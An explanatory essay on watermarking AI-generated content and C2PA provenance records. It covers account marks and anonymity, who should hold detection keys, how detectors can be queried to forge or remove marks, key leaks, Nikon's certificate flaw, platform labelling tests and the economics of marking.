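The case for account marks is strongest when someone repeatedly harms others in public. Labeling a pornographic deepfake as synthetic does little for the person it depicts, because viewers may not care that it is fake. Finding the account that made it could prevent more. *QuantileMark* (2026), which proposes an account mark for text, adds that the mark matters only if the user shares the text, and that only the provider can link it to a person. On this view, marking intrudes less than reading everyone's conversations.

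Neither point protects people who publish anonymously. They have to share a text for it to have any effect, and the person they fear may be able to compel the provider to identify them. Fu and Russell mention using a model to rephrase a text and disguise its author. An employee might do this before sending a complaint to a newspaper, so that colleagues won't recognise the writing style. If the model adds an account mark as it rephrases the complaint, that mark could be used to identify the employee.

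A mark that encodes an account number can identify a customer even when the provider's logs no longer can. Providers often have logs that could identify the same person, but searching them usually requires the provider to have kept the conversation, while the mark stays in every published copy. If the provider keeps the table of account numbers, an official could trace a model-written leaflet years after the provider deleted the conversation. If the same number appears in everything a customer generates, anyone who obtains the detector can also link that person's anonymous posts to one another without knowing their name.

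A provider can limit these risks by using a new random number for each conversation and deleting the link to the account after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking* likewise recommends anonymising or encrypting the message. Deletion would protect people only if the provider could not quietly extend the period. It would also prevent investigators from tracing harm that comes to light later, such as a fraud that the victim takes a year to report to the police.

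Account marks are easiest to justify for realistic images, video and cloned voices. These cause harm by circulating, and images and video can hold a number long enough to identify an account. The case for marking all text is much weaker. Short texts carry too little information to pick out one account among a billion reliably, and people with a strong reason to hide can reword their text or use an unmarked model. The people still easiest to trace would include many who had no reason to expect anyone to look for them.

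## Who holds the keys and who may run the detector

Only the provider has to read an account mark, because only the provider can link the number to a customer. A copyright owner is in a similar position. With Cox and colleagues' method, a photographer can draw a new random pattern for each picture, keep the patterns private, and reveal one if a dispute reaches court. If that pattern becomes public, only that picture loses its protection.

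With public labels, many people need detection results every day for years. A newspaper may want to check a photograph at any hour, and a social network may want to check every upload. An AI company can't easily use a new key for each file, because someone who finds the file online wouldn't know which key to try. A few keys therefore have to serve for billions of files.

### Why companies keep detectors on their own servers

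In most schemes, the key that detects a mark can also be used to forge it. Anyone who can recreate the green lists, for example, can favour green words in a text of their own. Some image schemes use separate networks to write and read the mark, but someone with a copy of the reading network can adjust a picture little by little until the network detects a mark.

A company can keep the key on its own server and return only results, as SDMI did with its online detector. This stops people from copying the key, but they can still learn from the results of their queries. *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (Gleichauf and Geer, 2024) describes attackers who keep altering a text and testing it until they have a version they like that also passes.

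How easily someone can forge a watermark by querying the detector depends on what the detector reports. Suppose it gives the green-list score for a 200-token text that a person wrote. About 100 tokens will be green by chance, and the text needs 129 to exceed the threshold of 4. A forger can repeatedly replace a word with a synonym, query the detector, and keep the change if the score rises. Each replacement can change the colour of two tokens, so about a hundred queries should be enough. If the detector reports only "marked" or "not marked", the forger learns almost nothing until the result changes to "marked".

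### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya named the "detection dilemma" in a 2021 paper on tools for spotting deepfakes. As Susser and colleagues summarise it, detection tools become less effective as more people gain access to them, because evaders learn to get around them. Restricting access protects the tool but excludes many people who need it.

The dilemma is less serious for analysts estimating how much synthetic content circulates. Susser and colleagues point out that the main difficulty there is getting a representative sample.

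How much a detector helps someone remove a watermark also depends on the medium. A person can have another model rewrite a whole text passage and be fairly confident, without a detector, that the watermark is gone. A detector is more useful for removing a robust image watermark, because the picture looks the same whether or not the attempt worked. If evasion were the only concern, companies would have more reason to restrict image detectors than text detectors.

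Anyone can use Google's and OpenAI's image detectors, but OpenAI and Anthropic let only selected organisations check text. Rijo reports that OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping its text detector off the public web. With error rates like those of current text detectors, this reason is sound, because a teacher who pastes in a short essay could easily misread a positive or a negative result.

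### Detectors now in use

Google introduced its SynthID Detector in May 2025 for journalists, media professionals and researchers. It opened the website to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and that Google expects to add Apple soon.

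Users must sign in and can check only a limited number of files a day. The terms forbid automated bulk checking. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a "media signature", a short-lived fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. The signature could help Google notice someone uploading many slight variations of one picture, though a patient attacker could spread them over several days.

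OpenAI previewed its own public tool in May 2026, at first only for images. In July it added audio and an interface that lets other companies build checks into their software. The tool looks for SynthID and signed provenance records, but only those linked to OpenAI's products. Someone with a picture from an unknown source may therefore have to try several companies' tools.

For a long time, Meta used detection mainly inside its own platforms, where it labels some posts based on its own and other companies' marks and metadata. In July 2026 it previewed a public checker alongside its image generator, Muse Image.

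| Detector | Who may use it | What it accepts | Whose marks it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao |
| OpenAI's verification page | The public, one file at a time | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI |
| Meta's checker | The public, as a preview | Images | Meta |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Text | OpenAI |
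| Anthropic's text detector | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Text | Anthropic |

Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those eligible to use the detector, and plans to widen access. This covers many of the people who investigate deception. However, a university could qualify while a student it accuses could not, leaving the student unable to repeat the test or try it on earlier essays. An organisation that uses such a result against someone should at least let that person have other texts tested.

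Individual checks cover only a tiny part of what companies mark. Google had marked just over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 and over 180 billion by October, an increase of roughly 570 million a day. Its checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle about one million requests a day. Most people will therefore learn that something is synthetic only if a platform checks it for them, and platforms need bulk access to do that, which the public website forbids.

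### What a negative result means

Google's detector reports either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also indicates which segments carry the mark. This helps a journalist find an inserted scene, but it also helps someone trying to remove the watermark find the parts they missed.

Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. That is too strong, because in its sample result Google says only that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and warns that someone may have changed the file since. Someone may also have forged the mark.

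A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Even an unedited file from a participating company may carry no mark if it was made before the company adopted SynthID. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking interface, describes "not_detected" as an absence of evidence.

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is synthetic. Half of all synthetic pictures carry a mark that the detector recognises, and it finds 98% of those marks. It will then miss 51% of synthetic pictures, so after a negative result the chance that this one is synthetic is

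0.51 / (0.51 + 1) ≈ 34%

This ignores false positives, which barely affect the result. If the picture is likely to come from someone who deliberately chose an unmarked generator, the share of such AI-generated pictures with a recognisable mark might be only 10%. The chance that the picture is AI-generated would still be 47% after a negative result, so the journalist would have learned almost nothing. A negative result is therefore less informative about the people a journalist has most reason to suspect than about careless people.

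### Limits that stop attackers and auditors alike

A daily limit slows an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose each account can check 50 files a day and an attack needs 3,000 queries, about as many as the nudging attack on Cox and colleagues' method. One account would need 60 days, but 60 accounts could finish in a day. Distillers have already opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a well-funded group would probably have little trouble opening 60. The limits do more to stop casual users from automating an attack.

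The same limits hinder outside auditors. If a detector makes no errors on *n* unmarked files, the auditor can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 files. Uploading them by hand at 50 a day would take two months and would look much like an attack to the company. Rijo notes that Google publishes no accuracy rates on its detector pages, although it acknowledges there that the detector can flag unmarked content in very rare cases. The published results for SynthID-O come from Google's own researchers.

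Small outside tests can still be useful. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports that Reuters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image and tried them on Meta's checker. The checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after the reporters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. With so few pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. But the 80 uploads were enough to show that Meta needed to qualify its website's claim that the tool could identify cropped images. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal.

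Companies can resolve much of this conflict by giving known auditors separate access. OpenAI lets organisations apply for higher limits on its checking interface, which might work for this. Its rules forbid repeated queries meant to reverse-engineer or evade a watermark, and bar users from inferring an account or individual creator from a result. But a company that decides who gets higher limits can turn away an auditor it expects to be critical, so someone outside the company should have a say.

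### Watermarks that anyone can check

A digital signature comes with a public key that can verify signatures but can't create them. A watermark that worked this way would let anyone run the detector without letting them forge the mark.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues built such a mark for text in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
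2. The software computes a hash of the passage and signs it with the secret key. The signature is a string of several hundred bits.
3. The model continues in short blocks, each of which carries one bit of the signature. The software generates a block, computes a one-bit hash of it, and tries again if the bit is wrong. This takes two attempts on average.
4. A reader recomputes the hash of the opening passage, collects the bits from the later blocks, and checks the signature with the public key.

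The reader doesn't need the company's permission, and the company never sees the text. The company can't give a false answer either, and the check still works if it closes. But the mark needs a lot of text. If the signature has 384 bits and each bit takes five tokens, the blocks alone come to 1,920 tokens.

The mark is also fragile, because changing one word in the opening passage changes its hash, and the signature no longer matches. Error correction can repair damage to the blocks that carry the signature, but not to the words that the company signed. A long document can contain several signed passages, so cutting it up may leave one intact, but an evader can change a word in each. Anyone can also run the detector privately as often as they like, leaving no log for the company to examine.

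Christ and Gunn took a different approach in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), hiding a codeword in the model's choices. The codeword looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can still recognise it after a fixed share of it has been randomly changed. They also describe a version with both a tolerant test and an exact one, as Zhao and colleagues later recommended. The tolerant test needs the secret key, so the public can run only the exact test, which needs just a public key but is fragile.

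A label that the public could check for itself would also need to be robust and hard to forge. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that such a watermarking scheme can exist in principle for images, but concluded that some of its components could not be built without a major advance in deep learning.

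If the company signs the exact pixels, compressing the picture breaks the signature. It could instead sign a summary that stays the same after compression or cropping but changes when someone alters what the picture shows. The summary also has to withstand attackers, who can study the public software that computes it. They will look for a small alteration that changes the summary, which removes the mark, or a different picture with the same summary, which allows a forgery. Neural networks that summarise pictures are vulnerable to these attacks for much the same reason that adversarial examples fool classifiers.

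Susser and colleagues also doubt that publicly detectable marks will be very robust. For now, such marks have much the same strengths and weaknesses as signed records, so labelling still depends on someone who holds a secret key and runs the detector for everyone else.

### When a key leaks or a detector fails unnoticed

Gleichauf, a former technology executive, and Geer, a computer security specialist, compare watermarks with the systems that protect ordinary encryption keys. Those systems have a *trust anchor*, a component everyone has to trust because nothing else verifies it. This is usually a "root" key that its holder keeps offline and uses to sign the keys below it. If one of the lower keys leaks, only that branch of the system becomes unreliable.

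They argue that hidden marks have no such hierarchy, because everything depends on one shared secret, the marking algorithm. If it leaks, all the marks the issuer ever made become untrustworthy. This is too pessimistic for many current text watermarks, whose security depends on a key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their whole method, and OpenAI plans to release its text watermarking technology as open source. A company can therefore change its key every month without changing the method. The argument fits image marks better, because their secret is a pair of trained networks that a company can't replace as quickly.

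Changing keys has a drawback too, because the detector has to try each one. After five years of monthly changes, it would try 60 keys on every text. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, the rate for each key could be only about 0.017%. In the green-list example, where a marked model chooses green words 70% of the time, a typical text would then need 81 tokens to reach the threshold instead of 34. The extra length is small for an article but rules out many short posts.

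A leak also makes matches with older text unreliable. If the key for March leaks in June, a forger can mark new text with it, and the mark doesn't show when it was made. The company then has to stop relying on any match with that key, including matches with text its model wrote in March.

Gleichauf and Geer suggest preparing for a broken algorithm with what security engineers call "algorithm agility". A company installs two algorithms in advance and chooses between them at random, so that it knows both work and can switch one off if somebody breaks it. They leave open whether this would work for watermarks. It would protect new content, which the company could immediately mark with the remaining algorithm, but not files already in circulation.

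They also cite "no silent failure", a basic rule of security design that somebody should notice when a defence breaks. Watermarks can easily violate this rule. If a software update accidentally turns off marking, the detector returns "not detected", which is also the correct result for most files. If someone steals the key, forged marks look the same as genuine ones. And if the organisation running the detector is dishonest or has been hacked, the person who requested the check has no independent way to tell.

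Regular tests can reveal some of these failures. An auditor could generate 100 new pictures a day with a company's model and submit them to the detector alongside 100 ordinary photographs. If the detector normally finds 98 marks and one day finds 60, something has gone wrong. A stolen key is harder to discover because the detector still works normally. A provider that stores its output has the best chance of noticing the theft, since it can look for marked texts that its model never produced.

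Security engineers also check whether a key is still valid each time they rely on it. Browsers, for example, can use a status service to check whether the issuer of a website's certificate has withdrawn it. A detection service could similarly publish the date it stopped trusting each key. This would help people reconsider old results, but only after someone had discovered that a key had leaked.

### Four possible custodians

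Gleichauf and Geer ask whether there should be one watermark authority or many, and who would be liable if a mark were compromised. A single authority would be like the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. The table compares four possible holders of the detection key for schemes that must keep it secret.

| Custodian | Who can audit error rates? | Who can refuse a query? | What happens if a key leaks? | What happens if the AI company closes? |
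|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider, and outsiders within its query limits | The provider | It can change the key at once, but may keep the leak quiet | Detection stops unless someone takes over the key |
| An industry consortium | Member companies, and any auditor they admit | The consortium, under its members' rules | A shared key exposes every member, while separate keys expose only one | Other members can keep the detector running |
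| An independent body | Its own staff and outside reviewers | The body, ideally under published rules with a right of appeal | It must get each affected provider to change keys | It can keep checking old content if it has funding |
| A government | A public auditor or court, where these are independent | An agency, perhaps on security grounds | It may keep the leak secret | It can keep checking old content |

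A provider keeping the key itself limits the risk of misuse, because the provider already needs the key to mark its output and anyone else who held it could also leak it or use it to forge marks. The weakness is that the provider has a stake in what the detector finds. If a fake recording damaged a candidate a week before an election, the company whose model made it would have to confirm this with its own detector, and a positive result could hurt the company. The same company would gain from a positive result in a dispute over whether another model was distilled from its own.

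Google's arrangement with its partners partly resembles a consortium because one website recognises four companies' marks, but Google developed the technology, runs the website and sets its terms. In a real consortium, the members would share control. The body that manages AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs, could impose common rules on manufacturers, but it served its member companies. Rival AI companies have a reason to expose errors in each other's marks, but they also share an interest in avoiding publicity that would discredit them all.

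One criterion in a study published by the European Commission (2026) is whether a unified approach to detection could work across providers and technologies. Providers could offer a common service without sharing a key if one website forwarded each file to every provider's own detector and collected the results. But every provider would then receive the file, which might be a confidential document or an intimate picture. Combining the detectors would also increase false positives, since ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked files would together flag about 1%.

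An independent body would have less reason than a provider to hide an embarrassing result. But if it held all the providers' keys, it could forge all their marks, and a thief could steal every key in one break-in. Splitting each key among, say, five organisations, so that any three could use it together, would reduce both risks but would slow detection, especially for image marks that need a neural network to read them.

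Government custody is the most dangerous of the four. Gleichauf and Geer expect some states to work hard to produce text that appears to carry an enemy's watermark. A state that held the keys to its own companies' watermarks could forge them effortlessly. It could also refuse to check a recording that embarrassed a minister, or report a genuine one as synthetic. If one government received the keys, others would ask for them. If 27 national authorities held keys and each had a 1% chance of leaking one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 24%.

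These risks come from possessing the key, which an auditor doesn't need. An independent body could send a provider's detector thousands of marked and unmarked files without saying which are which, and publish the error rates. It could also hear appeals from people whose files the provider refused to check. The provider would keep the key but would no longer be the only source of information about how well its detector works. This arrangement seems better than giving the key to any of the other three custodians, as long as the auditor has bulk access that the provider can't withdraw after a bad report.

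A company may close and stop running its detector. To prepare for this, it could deposit a copy of its key, split among several organisations, for an independent body to use only if the detector shuts down. Publishing the key instead would let anyone check the company's old output, but would also let anyone forge its mark. After that, a match would be useful evidence only if someone could show that the file existed before the key became public.

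## Signed provenance records (C2PA)

Anyone can check the signature on a signed provenance record with a public key, so verification doesn't depend on a secret detector. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the main standard, calls these records "Content Credentials".

### From credit for artists to labels for AI

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter in November 2019. The initiative stressed credit for creators, so that a photographer's name would stay with a picture as others copied it. The BBC, Microsoft and other partners were working on Project Origin, which aimed to let audiences check that a news clip came from its apparent publisher. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded C2PA. C2PA names both projects as influences on the first version of its standard, which it released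 in January 2022.

AI image generators became popular later that year. C2PA added a field for the type of source behind an action in October 2022, according to the version history in its specification (C2PA, 2026). Companies now use that field to disclose that a model made the content. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) reports that Adobe's and OpenAI's image generators were attaching records to their pictures by early 2024.

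Interest in credit and payment continued. Collomosse and Parsons, who both worked at Adobe, wanted provenance records to help pay artists whose work trains AI models. Earlier versions of the standard also included an assertion that let creators say whether they allowed AI training. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse) explains that creators could give separate answers for training and for other uses, and for generative and other AI. C2PA dropped the assertion from the core standard in January 2024, and it moved to an extension run by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The assertion is only a request, and a company that collects pictures from a site that strips metadata won't see it.

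*Content ARCs* proposes going further, with machine-readable licences and automatic payments. In Collomosse and Parsons's version, an AI picture's record identifies the model that made it, and the model's record lists its training pictures. Software then finds the training pictures that most resemble the new one and pays their owners. Deciding whom to pay is difficult because, as Balan and colleagues acknowledge, resemblance doesn't prove influence, and methods for measuring influence don't yet scale to billions of pictures.

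### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a news photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA.

1. **Assertions.** The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and the place. C2PA (2025) requires two assertions in every record: a list of actions, such as "created", and a link to the file's content.
2. **Hash binding.** That link is usually a hash of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
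3. **Claim.** The camera gathers references to all the assertions into one structure, the claim.
4. **Signature and certificate.** The camera signs the claim with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for that key.
5. **Edit history.** A picture editor crops the photograph in Photoshop. The software checks the camera's record, keeps it as an "ingredient", and adds a new record with the edits, a new hash and a new signature.
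6. **Checking.** A reader's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's Trust List.

Certificates expire, so a record also needs a trusted timestamp to remain valid. A camera without an internet connection can't get one immediately, but someone can add it later if the certificate is still valid.

An editor who uses the photograph in a new file can remove some assertions, such as the location. The new record must note the removal, and nobody may remove the list of actions or the hash.

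A social network that compresses the picture changes its hash, and many networks discard the metadata. Collomosse and Parsons describe a way to recover the record. Before publication, the publisher stores a copy of the record in an online repository and puts a watermark in the picture. The watermark only needs to hold an identification number. In their TrustMark system, a 100-bit watermark uses 28 bits for error correction and leaves 72 for the number. A browser extension reads the number and fetches the record. It then checks the picture against the record's *perceptual hash*, a summary of the picture's content that survives resizing.

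This watermark doesn't have to be secret, because if someone copies it to another picture, the perceptual hash in the record won't match. A copied SynthID mark is more harmful because the mark itself is the evidence. An attacker can still erase the watermark, and the software must then search the repository by perceptual hash alone.

Such searches can return the wrong record. For an older type of perceptual hash with 64 bits, Balan and colleagues give the probability that at least two of *n* pictures share a hash:

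*P*(*n*) ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*n*²/2⁶⁵)

This reaches 50% at about five billion pictures. Newer methods discriminate better, but C2PA still recommends that a person review matches found this way.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the signed content since. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature normally comes from the vendor of the hardware or software rather than from a person, and offers an extension for people who want to add their names.

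A C2PA signature doesn't prove that the statements in the signed record are true, and C2PA doesn't claim that it does. True statements can also accompany a fake image, since a camera can correctly record when and where someone photographed a screen showing one.

A record can still reveal that an unaltered picture is being presented out of context. Collomosse and Parsons cite human rights organisations that found most visual misinformation to be of this kind. A three-year-old timestamp, for example, shows that a photograph is not of yesterday's bombing. But whoever reuses the picture can strip the record first.

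### When the record and the watermark disagree

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made AI images whose valid records did not mention AI. They generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL, added a 256-bit watermark using Meta's Pixel Seal, and signed two copies of each picture. One copy's record disclosed the AI model, while the other's listed only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor" and left out the source-type field.

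All 500 misleading records passed the cryptographic check, and the detector found the AI watermark in every picture, reading at least 97.3% of the bits correctly against a threshold of 75%. The public Content Credentials Verify site, which doesn't check for watermarks, showed a sample picture as edited and didn't mention AI. It did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

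The contradiction also remained when the researchers compressed the pictures, cropped them by 10%, or simulated a screenshot before signing them. The detector still read at least 90.2% of the bits in every picture.

They then tested a simple joint check. If a picture has a valid record that doesn't disclose AI use, and the detector finds an AI watermark, the software reports a conflict. The check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with a conflict. This is strong evidence that software can easily compare the two signals, but not that the check would be as accurate in general use, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one robust watermark, and tested only images.

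The deception may also be slightly harder than the experiment suggests. Since September 2024, the standard has required an ordinary record to include a "created" or "opened" action. The misleading record, as printed, has neither, so strict software might reject it. A deceiver could add "opened" without mentioning AI, but would still need a trusted certificate to avoid the warning. Nemecek and colleagues suggest getting one by editing the picture in a product such as Photoshop, but they did not test this.

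Such a conflict can arise without anyone lying. A designer might download an AI picture from a site that has stripped its record, brighten it, and export it with a truthful record of that edit. Because this record is incomplete, a reader may wrongly assume that a person made the original. Someone could also forge an AI watermark on a real photograph and re-sign it. The joint check therefore shows that a picture needs investigation, but not which signal is wrong.

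### Nikon's certificates

Nikon released its first C2PA service, for the Z6 III camera, on 27 August 2025. Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Eight days later, it confirmed a fault, according to an email published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

A photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with an unsigned image and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which he generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format, and used the same mode to produce an exact copy with a signature. The checking software accepted the signature.

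Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped people from installing new certificates, and cameras that already had one could presumably keep signing. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. That was the right response, but it also hurt photographers who had done nothing wrong. Revocation helps only if verification software checks whether a certificate is still valid.

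C2PA's *FAQs* describe faking a record as infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Horshack got the camera to sign a false picture with a genuine key without breaking any of those standards, so the claim holds for the signature but not for the whole system. C2PA's conformance programme, launched in late 2025, evaluates the security of products as well as their file formats, which should reduce such failures but can't rule them out.

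### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Viewers see a label only if the platform reads the record and displays what it finds. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. One video isn't enough to estimate a failure rate reliably, but this was an easy test because nobody had tried to hide the video's origin.

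Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

The results improved in a second test in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

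| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The platforms weren't responsible for every failure. Meta did not seem to attach records to content from its own generator, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content correctly, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Labelling can therefore work when the generator attaches a record and the platform uses it.

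A record can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button preserved the record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without one.

### Whether C2PA resembles DRM

C2PA rejects the comparison with DRM because its records don't restrict what anyone can do with a file. That is true of the standard as written, but C2PA does resemble DRM in how it protects keys and approves products.

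| | Blu-ray copy protection | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the check fails? | The player may stop the film | The file opens normally, perhaps with a warning |
| Where is the secret key? | In the player | In the camera, or with the software or service that signs |
| Who approves products? | The body that licenses the encryption | C2PA, through its conformance programme |
| Does the user want the technology to work? | Rarely | Often, if the user wants to prove a file's origin |

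Horshack's attack resembles attacks on DRM because it made a device in its owner's hands break its maker's rules. "Break once, break everywhere" also applied, since anyone with the same camera and a certificate could have repeated the attack. But most photographers have no reason to attack a feature that helps them prove their work is real. That makes C2PA easier to defend than copy protection, except against the few people who want a false picture signed.

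The licensing proposals bring C2PA closer to DRM in purpose, though not in method. Balan and colleagues want contracts to enforce the licences and explicitly reject using them to control access. The difference would shrink if platforms refused files without a trusted record, because people would then need one to publish there.

### Who controls the Trust List

C2PA decides which certificate authorities may join its Trust List, and those authorities may issue certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's evaluation. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on the 11-member steering committee that governs the organisation. These companies also make AI generators and own large platforms, so they help set the rules for checking their own output. C2PA replies that over 300 organisations and individuals take part, that any member can join the technical work, and that any certificate authority that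 meets the published requirements can apply.

Toolmakers don't have to join C2PA or pay a licence fee, but to get a trusted certificate they must pass a security evaluation, sign a legal agreement and pay whatever the certificate authority charges. An interim list offered another route, but C2PA planned to close it to new entries on 1 January 2026. A developer without a trusted certificate can still produce valid records, but readers may see a warning like the one Nemecek and colleagues got.

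Small open-source projects probably face a security problem as well as a financial one. If a program contains its signing key, anyone can extract the key. If users can change the program, they can make it sign false statements. The developer could run a signing server instead, but someone has to pay for it and keep it secure.

The standard lets verification software use additional trust lists, so a newspaper could decide to trust an app from a small human rights group. This works well for newsrooms with technical staff, but it does less for the group's credibility on a social network that uses only the default list.

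### Risks to anonymous witnesses

WITNESS (2022), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, co-chaired C2PA's task force on threats and harms and raised concerns about anonymity early on. The standard's 2024 revision removed named people from its core. C2PA says this protects privacy and that extensions can add names where people understand the risks.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* includes a hypothetical scenario that Masnick (2026) quotes in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software, which by default adds it to every file through the CAWG extension. She later sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group, believing that she is anonymous, but the clip carries her name. The scenario depends on a badly chosen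 default, but C2PA's reply is incomplete because leaving names out of the core standard doesn't help if popular software adds them.

Records can identify people even if they contain no names. WITNESS warns that someone who collected a photographer's records over several months could combine times, places and device identifiers to map the photographer's movements.

The system for recovering stripped records adds another risk. A witness may delete the metadata before publishing a video, but if the software has already stored the record online and watermarked the video, anyone with access to the repository may be able to recover the record. C2PA leaves privacy policies to the organisations that run the repositories.

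*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. A photographer documenting abuses could prove a connection to a news agency without revealing their name, even to the agency. This would also protect the agency, since no government could force it to reveal a name it doesn't know. These methods would not hide a location the photographer left in the record, and they help only people an organisation has already agreed to vouch for.

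### Why honest publishers benefit most

C2PA lets creators and publishers decide whether a file carries provenance data, and honest publishers have good reasons to include it. In May, Canon (2026) introduced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks a picture's history. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* described a trial on some of the British government's own output. That month, 小寺 (2026) used the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* to argue that C2PA's role is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is authentic.

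These publishers keep their original files, can afford certificates and want people to check their work. A publisher that signs everything can also expose impostors. If viewers know that every official video carries a record, an unsigned video presented as a ministry announcement looks suspicious, provided they see it on a platform that preserves these records.

A deceiver can simply leave the record out. How much its absence reveals depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose a viewer initially thinks a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake, a share *p* of genuine pictures reach viewers with a valid record, and no fakes do. If the picture has no record, the probability that it is fake is

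1 / (2 − *p*)

If 5% of genuine pictures have records, the answer is 51%, so the viewer has learned almost nothing. If 95% have them, the answer is also about 95%. Reaching that level would require nearly every camera, editing program and platform to preserve records, and the platform tests fell far short of that. Viewers would also become suspicious of the remaining 5% of genuine pictures, including those from witnesses who left out the record for their own safety.

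## Who gains from marking and who bears the cost

Publishers and studios that mark their own work keep most of the benefit. An AI company that marks its output for public safety pays for the marking, runs the detector and deals with complaints about errors, and it may lose customers who don't want marked text. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as teachers checking essays, voters trying to recognise a fake recording, and rival AI companies that want to keep synthetic text out of their training data.

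Marking usually takes little extra computation. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and needs no extra tokens. Phan and colleagues note that methods that generate several candidates and reject some can slow a service more. Marking could hurt a provider much more by driving away customers.

### Two providers and one decision

Suppose companies A and B sell similar chatbots, and each has €1 billion in yearly revenue. Marking costs each of them €10 million. If only one company marks its text, it loses a tenth of its revenue to the other. If both do, neither loses customers, because there is no unmarked chatbot to switch to. The table shows how each company's yearly income changes, in millions of euros.

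| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A −10, B −10 | A −110, B +100 |
| A doesn't mark | A +100, B −110 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A is €110 million better off without marks, and the same is true for B. So neither company marks its text. If each company's marks would be worth €80 million a year to the public, society misses out on a net benefit of €140 million.

Both companies prefer that neither marks, because the benefit of marking goes to others. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players would rather cooperate than both defect. An industry agreement would reduce each company's cost of marking from €110 million to €10 million, but the companies would still need a reason to sign, such as a better reputation or the hope of avoiding a stricter law. Each could also gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and a third company that never signed could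 take customers from both.

If a private use for the mark, such as detecting distillation, were worth more than €10 million to each company, both companies would be better off if they both marked their text than if neither did. But it would have to be worth more than €110 million before a company would mark its text regardless of what its rival did.

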